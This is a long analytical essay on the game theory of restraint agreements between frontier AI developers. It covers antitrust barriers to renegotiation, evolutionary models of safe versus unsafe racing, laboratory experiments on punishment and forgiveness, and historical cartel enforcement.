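Competitors usually have to talk to each other to call off a punishment, and the law can discourage them from talking. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids firms to meet and discuss prices. McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, argues that this ban may make collusion easier, although economists have generally concluded that it makes collusion harder. A law that penalizes meetings, though not heavily, may benefit firms by keeping them from renegotiating their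 punishments.

For example, the two developers could punish a defection with two years of racing and then return to restraint. At δ = 0.8 this deters cheating, provided the companies don't cut the race short. Forgiving the defection when the race begins would raise each company's payoff from 11.4 to 15, a gain of 3.6. Setting up the agreement in the first place, when the alternative is permanent racing, gains each company 10.

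If a meeting carries a legal risk of 5 for each company, they will meet to make the agreement but not to forgive a breach of it, so the threat holds. If the risk is 2, they will meet for both purposes, and the threat is empty. If it is 12, they will never make the agreement. McCutcheon thinks this kind of reasoning can also explain why the legislature chose small penalties for the Sherman Act.

AI developers face a legal risk when they talk about slowing down. In September 2026, an antitrust suit accused four developers of coordinating to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) (SpaceXAI is another name for xAI). Just Security notes that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust worries for the lack of collaboration on security risks.

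Amodei has asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The pace of development is a harder subject. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies' 2014 policy on sharing cybersecurity information offers a model for exchanging technical warnings, but does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate their pace or release dates. That uncertainty would extend to talks about forgiving a company that trained too fast, because those talks would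 concern pace.

If the government makes these talks lawful and cheap, developers will find it easier both to reach an agreement and to forgive a breach. By McCutcheon's reasoning, the threat of a temporary race would then no longer be credible. Penance would remain credible as long as the injured company gains more from the penance than from forgiving, however cheap the talks are. An exemption could also let companies set limits and check compliance freely, but require a government's consent to lift a penalty.

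McCutcheon's argument may not carry over neatly to AI. Limits written for one generation of models would soon be out of date, so the companies would have to meet regularly anyway and could forgive a violation without arranging an extra meeting. AI executives also negotiate in public. The chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined Amodei's call for pacing on the day he published it, according to Holland & Knight. A company could also offer a fresh start in a blog post, although a public exchange of such offers might become evidence in an antitrust suit.

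### What can hold a punishment in place

The sceptic's argument has a weakness, because a fresh start is worth 15 only if the restored agreement lasts, and it lasts only if the companies expect to punish the next defection. If they expect to forgive every time, the defector will cheat again, and the injured company may be no better off than if it had kept racing. It should therefore agree to forgive "just this once" only if it has some reason to believe the next time will be different.

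Pearce's 1987 definition uses a similar idea. As Farrell and Maskin describe it, a punishment is open to objection only if the parties could switch to another workable plan that would leave them better off even at that plan's worst moment. This condition is hard to meet because the alternative plan needs punishments of its own. Under Pearce's definition, the parties' loss from renegotiation approaches zero as they become more patient.

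**Reputation.** A company that refuses one attractive offer may gain a reputation for toughness, which protects it against later defections by that competitor and others. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* gives an example in which this fails. A chain store faces a challenger in each of 20 markets in turn, and would like to scare off the later ones by fighting the first. Because everybody knows that it won't fight in the last market, it has no reason to fight in the one before, and so on back to the first. Cooperation fails in the same way when the last round is known.

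A reputation can survive if nobody knows when the contest will end, or if competitors suspect that the company would fight even at a loss. AI developers may get few chances to build a reputation, because there are few of them and a breach of an agreement might happen only once or twice. The race could also be over before the reputation becomes useful.

Offering forgiveness can itself be risky. In Asheim's 1989 model, which Farrell and Maskin summarize, either party can insist at any time on returning to the original plan. A company might pretend to accept a fresh start, cheat again and then demand a return to the plan, under which its second defection goes unpunished. If each company expects this of the other, neither dares to renegotiate. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, find that parties can also deter such offers by agreeing to penalize whoever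 proposes forgiveness and reward whoever refuses it.

**Third parties.** An outsider can keep a punishment in place if it decides when the punishment ends and gains nothing from ending it early. A regulator that collects a fine meets both conditions. But if the punishment is two years of unrestrained racing, a government would probably press the companies to end it early because the racing is dangerous. Outsiders are therefore better suited to enforcing penalties that create no new danger.

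A group may sometimes be able to enforce cooperation without an outsider. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that the threat to expel defectors can promote cooperation even though the remaining members would rather not lose anyone.

**Automatic triggers.** Companies can also arrange for a punishment to start automatically, before anyone has time to offer to renegotiate. A contract could release the other companies from their limits as soon as an auditor reports a breach, or a cloud provider could cut off the defector's computing power. But the parties to a contract can usually cancel it if they all agree, and after a defection they may well do so. A trigger is much harder to undo if someone outside the agreement must also consent. This would also make it harder to correct an auditor's mistake, so the companies would need a quick appeal process that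 they couldn't use to forgive a real breach.

**Compensation.** Suppose that, a year after cheating, the defector pays the injured company 2.8 and both go straight back to restraint. From then on, the defector gets 12.2 and the injured company gets 17.8. Cheating is then worth 5 + 0.8 × 12.2 = 14.76, still less than the 15 from continued restraint, and the injured company has no reason to waive the payment. Both do better than with a year of penance, which gave them 12 and 17, because together they get 6 from a year of joint restraint but only 5 from a year in which one of them races alone. Goldlücke and Kranz (2013), in *Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts*, work out which agreements can survive renegotiation when the players can pay each other in every period.

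Compensation also helps a cautious punisher, because nobody has to race to collect it. The difficulty is getting the defector to pay. It will pay up to 3 to avoid a year of penance, but it can refuse if its competitors are too afraid of accidents to go ahead alone, because then they cannot credibly threaten penance. The companies could solve this by each leaving a deposit with an outside trustee before the agreement begins.

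In the example, a deposit of 2.5 is just enough to deter. A company that expects to win the race outright might need to deposit more than it could raise. Competitors who compensate each other for breaches of an agreement to limit development would also look very much like a cartel to a court, so the companies would probably want government approval before setting up such a fund.

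## Formal models of AI races in which developers can punish one another

In the theory so far, companies foresee how their competitors will respond and choose accordingly. In a family of models by The Anh Han of Teesside University and his co-authors, companies instead copy whatever has worked for others. The models show which habits, including punishing, spread through an industry as a result.

### The race

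*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes two companies racing to dominate some field of AI. The race is W steps long. In each round, a company either follows safety precautions, which costs it c, or skips them. A safe company completes one step per round, and an unsafe company completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. The companies also share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split equally if they finish together.

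In each round that a company skips precautions, outsiders find out with probability q, and the company then earns nothing that round. The company may also suffer a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. The probability of disaster is p for a company that is always unsafe, and proportionally lower for one that is unsafe only some of the time.

Before the prize and any disaster, a company's expected earnings in one round are:

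| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | b/2 − c | (1 − q)b/(s + 1) + qb − c |
| Company is unsafe | (1 − q)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − q²)b/2 |

The terms with q appear because a company takes the whole market when outsiders catch only its rival. Han and his co-authors usually set b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. If nobody is caught, a safe company then earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe company earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. Skipping precautions therefore earns more in any single round, and two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones, so only the risk of disaster can make safety worthwhile.

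Now add a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 steps. Two safe companies finish together after 100 rounds, so the prize adds 50 per round to each company's earnings. Two unsafe companies finish after about 67 rounds, so it adds 75. If p is 0.6, unsafe companies keep on average only 40% of what they earn. The average earnings per round over the whole race are then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
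|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Company is unsafe | 61 | 30.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If p is above about 0.67, an unsafe company earns less than 51 against a safe rival, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

### Copying instead of calculating

Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study animal behaviour, models which strategies spread when successful ones are copied more often. Han and his co-authors consider a population of 100 companies that meet in pairs. From time to time, one company compares its average earnings with another's and switches to the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−kd)), where d is the other's lead in earnings and k measures how strongly earnings influence the choice. If the other's lead is 10, the company switches 52% of the time when k is 0.01 and almost always when k is 1. Very rarely, a company tries a strategy at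 random. The model's output is the share of time that the population spends on each strategy.

In a large population, the strategy more likely to take over is the one that earns more when half the companies use each. In the example, safe companies would then average 25.8 and unsafe ones 45.9, so unsafe development spreads, although everyone would earn more if all were safe. For short races with a large prize, Han and colleagues find three zones:

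| Chance of disaster, p | With s = 1.5 | Which earns companies more if all do it | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/s | Below 0.33 | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| Between the limits | 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 1 − 1/(3s) | Above 0.78 | Safe development | Safe development |

They call the middle range the dilemma zone and argue that it is the only range in which short races need regulation to make them safer. The third column counts only the companies' earnings and leaves out any harm a disaster does to the public, so the 0.33 limit is too high for any technology whose accidents would harm outsiders. Han and his co-authors also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the rival too. In short races the limits stayed the same, partly because a safe company that is losing to an unsafe one has almost no earnings left to lose.

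The model also includes a form of reversion to racing. A conditionally safe company starts out safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. This does not help in short races. By the time the company reacts, its rival is half a step ahead. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival wins the whole prize. The threat works much better in a race of a million steps, where the prize adds only about 0.01 per round. If unsafe companies are never found out, always-safe companies displace them only when p is above 0.64, while conditionally safe companies do so when p is above 0.25. Part of this improvement comes from a generous assumption in the payoff formula, which exempts a company that copies its rival's unsafe conduct from the risk of disaster. Without the exemption, the threshold for conditionally safe companies would be 0.5.

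Being found out also matters only in long races. In a short race, it lowers an unsafe company's payoff by at most 2.4 in a round, while the prize is worth 150 per round before the risk of disaster. The result is the same even if a caught company loses its sales for many rounds. Public exposure that loses a company some customers but does not slow it down would therefore not deter cheating in this model.

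### Slowing a rival down

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add companies that punish unsafe rivals to a model of an AI race. A punisher always takes safety precautions. If its rival skipped them in the previous round, the punisher gives up s_α of its own speed to reduce the rival's speed by s_β. Han and colleagues suggest that real companies could punish a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities and the media, or by refusing to share knowledge and collaborate with it.

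They first consider punishments that cost both sides the same speed. With s = 1.5 and a race of 100 steps, their formulas give these limits:

| Speed each side loses | Punisher's speed | Unsafe rival's speed | Punishers displace unsafe companies if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | None | None | 0.33 |

The harshest punishment works throughout the dilemma zone, even though it stops both companies for good and leaves the punisher worse off than its target. The punisher still pays for its precautions and gets −1 per round, while the unsafe company gets 0. Punishers still spread because they earn 51 when they meet each other, and an unsafe company can no longer profit from meeting them. Han and colleagues point out that in ordinary social dilemmas, punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the target much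 more than the punisher.

Companies probably would not carry out this punishment. Companies in the model follow a fixed rule and do not decide, after a rival cheats, whether punishing is worthwhile. A company that could decide would get −1 from punishing and 0.6 from doing nothing. The threat is therefore not credible, even though the habit of punishing spreads in the model.

A punishment that slows the rival much more than the punisher doesn't have this problem. If the punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to slow its rival by 1, it moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5. The punisher then wins the whole prize after about 142 rounds, which is worth around 70 per round. It gains from punishing, as the injured company does in van Damme's scheme of penance.

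But a punishment this profitable also spreads where the companies would be better off without it. If the chance of disaster is only 0.1, companies earn about 69 per round when all are unsafe and 51 when all are safe, yet punishers can still displace unsafe companies. Han and his co-authors call this over-regulation. How much it matters depends on the harm to outsiders, which the model leaves out.

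The speed figures are also invented. A reduction of 1 means an unsafe company loses two thirds of its speed. Losing access to chips or cloud computing might slow a developer that much, but bad press or exclusion from safety research probably would not.

### Rewards

A company can also help safe rivals instead of hindering unsafe ones. In the same paper, a rewarding company gives up s_α of its own speed to make a safe rival faster by s_β, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. This improves on doing nothing only if the rival gains more speed than the rewarding company loses. When s_α is 0.3 and s_β is 1, rewarding companies displace unsafe ones if p is above 0.62.

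In the dilemma zone, punishment reduces unsafe development at least as well as rewards do, except when a reward takes a lot from the giver but benefits the recipient much more, such as a gain of 3 for a loss of 1.5. Rewards do not suppress risk-taking when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high. However, companies that give rewards never become common, because a safe company that accepts rewards without giving any always earns more.

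### Signing before the race

A restraint agreement punishes only companies that made a promise. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model this by letting two companies commit to safety before they race. The commitment takes effect only if both sign, and signing has a small cost. A company that refuses can skip precautions without being punished. There are five strategies:

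| Strategy | Signs? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Is safe if its rival also signs, otherwise unsafe; slows down a rival that signs and cheats |
| Lenient signatory | Yes | Does the same but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Is always unsafe |
| Open racer | No | Is always unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | Is always safe |

The race is the same as before, with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000, but k is now 1, so companies almost always copy more successful ones. Han and his co-authors compare an efficient punishment, which takes 0.3 from the punisher and 1 from the cheat, with an inefficient one that takes 1 from each.

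Under both punishments, open racers dominate when the risk is low, punishers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe outsiders dominate at higher risk. The efficient punishment produces more safety in the dilemma zone than the inefficient one. If developers could not commit, it would also suppress risk-taking across much of the low-risk zone, but when they can, open racers escape punishment because they promised nothing. Some cheats survive the inefficient punishment, since a cheat slowed to 0.5 still beats a punisher that has stopped completely.

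Much of the benefit comes from the signing itself. Signatories know before the race starts which companies have refused to sign, and they race against those companies from the first round, so a company that refuses and races openly gets no lead. At p = 0.6, an open racer earns 30.8 against a punisher, while two punishers earn 51 each, less the cost of signing. Conditionally safe companies in the 2019 model made the same threat, but they carried it out one round too late to prevent the lead.

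The freedom not to sign has a drawback if developers disagree about the danger. A developer that wrongly believes the risk is low will stay out and race, and the signatories will race against it. In the example, both then get 30.8 when they could have had 51.

In another version, an outside institution punishes developers that cheat by reducing their speed by 1 or 0.5. The results are similar, although the weaker penalty improves safety less in the dilemma zone.

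### Leaving the punishment to others

Punishing a company that breaks the agreement benefits everyone who wants the agreement to last, but only the punisher bears the burden. Each company may therefore keep the agreement but leave the punishing to others. Game theorists call this second-order free-riding, because the company free-rides on enforcement rather than on the agreement itself.

In the sanctions model, always-safe companies free-ride on punishers. If punishment lowers each side's payoff by 1, a punisher gets about −1 per round against an unsafe rival, while a safe company that doesn't punish gets 0.6. This gap should eliminate punishers quickly, but Han's method largely hides the effect. It assumes companies try new strategies so rarely that the population never contains more than two at once. Punishers and non-punishing safe companies therefore coexist only when no unsafe companies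 remain, and then both earn the same. Punishers may slowly disappear by chance, after which unsafe companies can return and new punishers can displace them in turn.

In their commitment model, Han and colleagues identify signatories that don't punish violators as free-riders, but the model uses the same method and so has the same limitation. Having an institution do the punishing removes the problem, because no competitor has to slow down to punish another. The model leaves out the cost of running the institution and assumes that the institution always acts.

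Free-riding would be a much bigger problem with three companies. Suppose one cheats, another punishes it at a small loss of its own speed, and the third keeps the agreement but doesn't punish. Their speeds are then 0.5, 0.7 and 1, so the third wins the whole prize. A developer that foresaw this would wait for another to punish the cheater. The members could agree to share the burden of punishing, or to punish any company that doesn't take part, as in Abreu's scheme, where a firm that stays out of the price war prolongs it.

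### Talks, hidden information and a handful of firms

No company in these models can offer or accept a fresh start, and Han and colleagues list apology and forgiveness among the subjects for later work. Their payoffs still show which punishments a company would keep up if it could agree to forgive. When both companies have stopped, each would gain by calling off the punishment and returning to 51 per round, so the threat is not credible if they can talk. A punisher that is winning the race at a speed of 0.7 against its target's 0.5 earns about 70 and would refuse the offer. A punisher would refuse in this way only if the punishment leaves it faster than its target and with more than about half of its normal speed.

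The models also assume that a company always sees whether its rival was safe in the previous round. Some newer work drops this assumption. Fudenberg and Koh model hidden progress, and they cite a 2024 study by Emery-Xu and colleagues of how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* lets two governments choose how closely to monitor each other, but covers only one review period. A programme that breaks out before the monitors catch it cannot be stopped or punished afterwards.

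Han's two punishment models cover only races between pairs of companies. The 2019 paper extends the basic race, without punishment, to larger groups and finds that safety is harder to sustain because one unsafe company is enough to win. With s = 1.5, the upper limit of the dilemma zone rises from 0.78 for two companies to 0.94 for five. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a related race game to more than two companies, with language models as the players. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in another 2026 model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh describe the firms in that model as deciding once and for all, so they cannot punish each other later.

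Real developers also differ in size and influence. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models companies in networks where a few compete with very many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe development was much less common in these networks than when every company competed with all the others. When all companies had the same number of competitors, the network made almost no difference. This suggests that regulators could concentrate on the few best-connected companies, but the simulations had at least 100 companies, far more than there are frontier developers.

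Copying is also a less convincing account of how developers behave because there are few of them. In these models, a strategy spreads only if companies run many races and see which strategies won. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, since AI development may also continue without a final winner. Developers could then learn from experience which punishments work, but if the first race settles everything, they will have no earlier results to copy and will have to predict how their rivals would respond.

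## Laboratory experiments on punishing and forgiving

In experiments where volunteers play for money, economists have tested whether people carry out threats that cost them something and whether they forgive a cheat who asks for a fresh start. The results support parts of the theory, but the volunteers also get angry.

### Talking before and after a betrayal

*Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) reports the closest test of the argument that a threat of punishment is not credible if the players can renegotiate. In the experiment, 346 undergraduates played up to 20 rounds of a pricing game, with a new opponent each round. Each round had two periods, and in each period both players chose a low, medium or high price.

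In the first period, two players who both chose the high price got 60 each. A player who chose the medium price against a high one got 114, and the cheated opponent lost 24. In the second period, players did best by matching each other, with 120 each at the high price, 90 at the medium and 30 at the low. The totals for a round were then:

| What happens | The cheat's total | The cheated player's total |
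|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | 180 | 180 |
| One cheats, then both choose low | 144 | 6 |
| One cheats, then both choose medium | 204 | 66 |
| One cheats, then both choose high | 234 | 96 |

Only the low price deters cheating, and it costs the cheat and the cheated player 90 each. Both sides would rather skip this punishment, as they would a return to racing, so theory predicts that players who can talk after the first period will always forgive, and that everybody will therefore cheat.

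Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth, 86% of the students chose the low price in the first period. After that, Cooper and Kühn gave different groups different ways to communicate:

| What players could send from round 11 | High prices in the first period |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Almost none |
| A proposal for first-period prices, from a menu | Rose at first, nearly gone by round 20 |
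| The same, plus a plan for the second period depending on the first | Rose at first, then fell to 12% |
| Free chat before the first period | Fell until round 17, then recovered to 72% |
| Free chat before each period | Highest on average, with no decline |

The chance to renegotiate therefore increased collusion, which theory had predicted it would destroy. The theory was right that players would forgive cheating, though. When one player had cheated, somebody proposed the high price for the second period in 89% of the chats, and 64% of those pairs then chose it. As a result, players who cheated on an agreement earned on average 10 more than players who kept one when the chats began, and 35 more a few rounds later, though most students still kept their agreements.

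Cooper and Kühn think the reason is that a chat after the betrayal also let the cheated player rebuke the cheat. In 73% of cases the cheated player did so, often rudely. Of the 76 students in this group, the 56 who were never rebuked cheated on only 2% of their agreements. Cooper and Kühn guess that these students kept their agreements because they would have hated being rebuked. The other 20 cheated on 49% of their agreements, and on 52% after somebody had rebuked them.

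So rebukes had no visible effect on the people who most needed deterring. Their effect on the other 56 is hard to establish, because Cooper and Kühn sorted students by whether they had received a rebuke, and students who rarely cheat will rarely get one. If the guess is right, rebukes kept cheating rare by restraining the majority. An industry with five frontier developers can't rely on that, since a single company that ignores criticism could restart the race.

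When players could chat only before the first period, they cheated in 10% of cases if the chat contained an explicit threat to choose the low price after any cheating, and in 35% if it didn't. Controlling for the rest of the conversation, receiving such a threat lowered the chance of cheating by about 26 percentage points. Receiving a promise of good behaviour or an appeal to the benefits of cooperation made no significant difference.

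Players with the longer menu could make the same threat, and they threatened punishment more often than those who could chat freely. But 90% of their threats were to charge the medium price, which still leaves a cheater with 204 instead of 180. Of the players who received a threat, 65% cheated, compared with 56% of the rest. A threat that is too mild is apparently no better than none. Companies could easily make the same mistake if they choose a penalty that sounds reasonable without comparing it with the gain from cheating. The White House Accord is closest to the short menu, where players could propose cooperation but not say what would follow a breach.

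Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, found a result closer to the theory. In their two-stage game, messages sent before play increased cooperation, but significantly less when players could also talk between the stages. One would expect this if players discount early threats because they hope to talk the other player out of punishing them later.

Cooper and Kühn attribute the disagreement to the limited set of messages in that experiment, which gave players no way to rebuke a cheat. They also ran a follow-up in which players could renegotiate, but only by choosing from a menu, and collusion neither rose nor fell. Neither study suggests that the chance to forgive helps cooperation by itself. The evidence fits the theory of renegotiation better than Cooper and Kühn's headline result suggests, because offers of forgiveness in their free chats usually came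 with an insult.

### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, studied whether people would pay to punish others. They put 112 students in groups of four. In each period, every student received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so a contributor lost 0.6 tokens on each one contributed, while the group as a whole gained.

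Every student played ten periods without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment periods, students saw what the others had contributed and could then buy penalty points against them. Each point cut the target's earnings for that period by 10%. The first two points against a person cost one token each, and further points cost more. A purely selfish player would never buy a point against someone they would not meet again, or in the last period, so under the standard assumptions the option to punish should have had no effect.

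| Average contribution, out of 20 | No punishment, all periods | Punishment, all periods | No punishment, last period | Punishment, last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every period | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of students contributed all their tokens in the last period with punishment, when they had no future cooperation to protect. Contributions also jumped as soon as Fehr and Gächter introduced the option to punish, before anyone had used it, so students evidently expected others to punish. Each student could have left the expense of punishing to others, but this second-order free-riding didn't stop the group from enforcing its standard. Fehr and Gächter attribute students' willingness to punish to anger at free-riders, which makes a threat credible even when carrying it out brings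 no material benefit.

Punishing a free-rider cost students much less than it took away. Suppose three students contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The fourth earns 44 tokens, instead of the 32 from contributing like the others. If the other three each buy one punishment point, they spend 3 tokens in total and take away 13.2. That leaves the free-rider with 30.8, so free-riding no longer pays. In practice, students punished much more harshly. In stable groups, those who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, which cost them about two thirds of their earnings.

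A return to racing has no such leverage, since in the two-developer example it hurts the punisher as much as the defector. Cooper and Kühn's game is a better guide to how people behave in that situation, because the low price hurts both players equally. Among players whose opponent had cheated, 55% abandoned the high price in the second period if they could not talk first, but only 35% did if they could. Some may have done so only because they feared being cheated again, so the share who meant to punish was probably lower.

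Fehr and Gächter's students could also punish without risking revenge, because punished students learned how many punishment points they had received in total but not who had sent them. A frontier developer would usually know which competitor had denounced it or cut it off. When Nikiforakis (2008) allowed punished players to retaliate, players became less willing to punish free-riders, and cooperation broke down.

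Punishment may not benefit the punisher even when nobody takes revenge. *Winners Don't Punish* (Dreber et al., 2008) let players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma pay to punish each other. This option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned the most punished the least. These players tended to respond to defection by withdrawing their own cooperation, much as an AI developer might return to racing after another breaks a restraint agreement.

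### Racing in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), which Han co-wrote, turns his race model into a game for people. The analysis covers 338 participants recruited online, with an average age of 28 and 44% from South Africa. Each played a company racing one competitor for "technological supremacy".

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. The speeds and earnings came from Han's 2019 model, in the case where outsiders catch nobody. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved a player 1.5 steps. Two Safe players earned 1 each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. In a mixed pair, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, for an average of nine rounds.

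The player with more steps at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

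Two players who always choose Safe can expect 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds, a total of 59. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 50 and 18, a total of 68, but they keep it only if they avoid a setback. If the maximum risk is p, their expected total falls to 68 × (1 − p), which is less than 59 when p is above about 13%.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
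|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

At a risk of 10%, a threat to race would deter nobody, because players do slightly better if both race than if both show restraint. At 60%, a race leaves each player 32 worse off than restraint would, so the threat is serious. The participants knew the exact risk, but developers have to guess it. The threat works only on developers whose guess is above the break-even point.

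The 13% figure depends on the game's payoffs and is not an estimate for AI. Racing in this game doesn't make the prize larger or bring it forward, so two players who race gain only the extra 9 from the rounds. If the prize were 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even risk would be below 2%. In Han's 2019 model, where racing also brings the prize forward, the break-even risk was 33%.

At the higher risks, cheating is unattractive for players who race from start to finish, as the last column of the table shows, but cheating only once can still be attractive. In a race of nine rounds, a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize by half a step. With a maximum risk of 90%, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback, and cheating once is worth about 99.

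The cheated player also has good reason to race in response. If the cheat chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds, an opponent who starts racing in the second round earns about 17, compared with about 5 for staying Safe. The opponent still finishes half a step behind and so runs no risk of a setback. This makes the threat to race more credible than it would be in reality, where a developer can cause an accident while racing even if it loses.

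Participants took a lot of risks. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60% but found no difference, although the higher risk reduced the value of a joint race from 27 to 7. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices.

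The difference between the 10% treatment and the other two is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, and 69% of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment.

The competitor's previous choice mattered more. In the main regressions, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the competitor had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. In the preregistered analysis, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance. People do seem to respond to racing by racing themselves, even when nobody has threatened to. But the data can't distinguish players who wanted to punish a competitor from those who wanted to keep up. The motive matters because a punisher might stop once the defector has suffered enough, whereas a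 company afraid of losing would keep racing.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title implies. The researchers looked for the effect only after their original predictions had failed. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This was barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players taking more risks when they were ahead. If the effect is real, penance would increase the defector's temptation to cut corners, because it works by making the defector fall behind.

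The participants could not talk to each other or make an agreement, and they could punish only by racing. Cooper and Kühn's students were in much the same position in the first ten rounds, before they could communicate, and their cooperation also collapsed. The experiment therefore shows how people race when they have agreed on nothing. Letting participants chat freely before the first round would make it a much better test of a restraint agreement.

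### From small stakes to companies

The stakes in these experiments were small. Cheating on an agreement in Cooper and Kühn's game gained a player at most 54 units, or about 42 cents, and the prize in the AI race experiment was worth £2. People can afford to be loyal, or to spend money on revenge, when so little is at stake. A company that could gain or lose billions may be less loyal and less willing to pay for revenge.

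Cooper and Kühn doubt that their result on rebukes would carry over to companies. Executives may be more likely than students to cheat without shame, because they are selected differently. Business may have its own norms, as poker does, where few people think bluffing is wrong. Executives also decide in groups and answer to superiors, so they may care more about their colleagues' opinion than about a competitor's.

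Explicit threats were rare at first in Cooper and Kühn's chats and became common only after students had cheated and been cheated several times. Developers might get one or two chances to learn to make such threats, and one of those could be the breach that ends the agreement. The students could also discuss prices freely, while competing companies that discuss the pace of development have to worry about antitrust law.

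Experiments are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how often companies would cheat. Students in different treatments played the same game for the same money, so the difference in results between free chat and menus is good evidence that the form of communication matters. The medium-price threat should fail with companies too, because the penalty is smaller than the gain from cheating. I would put much less weight on the results that depend on anger and embarrassment, at least for a board that has to justify an expensive punishment to its shareholders.

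## How cartels and self-policing industries treated cheats

Some cartels left detailed records of how they dealt with cheats when large sums were at stake. Cartel members usually investigated before they punished, and often let a small breach pass. When they did punish, many preferred to make the cheat compensate the others. They seldom started a price war, the equivalent of AI developers returning to racing. Industries that promised to police their own safety had mixed results, depending largely on who backed the promise.

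### What ended cartels

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed many studies of private cartels. The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample, but many collapsed within a year and others survived for decades.

Cheating ended only three of the 50 cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's study of detailed histories from 19 industries, though economists have often assumed that it is the main threat to cartels. New competitors ended just over a third, failed bargaining among the members about a quarter, and wars and legal action about another quarter. In four other samples, internal conflict ended between 24% and 59% of the cartels, but those figures combine cheating with open quarrels over market shares, so they don't show how often cheating was to blame. A dispute over how much each AI developer has to slow down could be as dangerous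 to an agreement as a secret training run.

Cheating destroyed only a small number of cartels, but the threat of punishment may have been why. Before the First World War, the American company Dow and a group of German producers had divided the world market for bromine. Once Dow saw that the war had stopped the Germans from exporting, and so from punishing it, it started selling in the regions reserved for them. A restraint agreement could fail in the same way if one developer's competitors lost their access to chips and could no longer threaten to race.

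Successful cartels put much of their effort into making cheating visible or impossible. In seven of the 19 industries, members sold through a joint agency, so they did not set their own prices. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that the threat of a price war may help a cartel, but that an actual price war is rarely a sign of success. Some of the harshest price wars they describe were against outsiders. When a new firm entered a route controlled by a merchant shipping cartel, the members sometimes cut their prices by half for about three months to drive it away.

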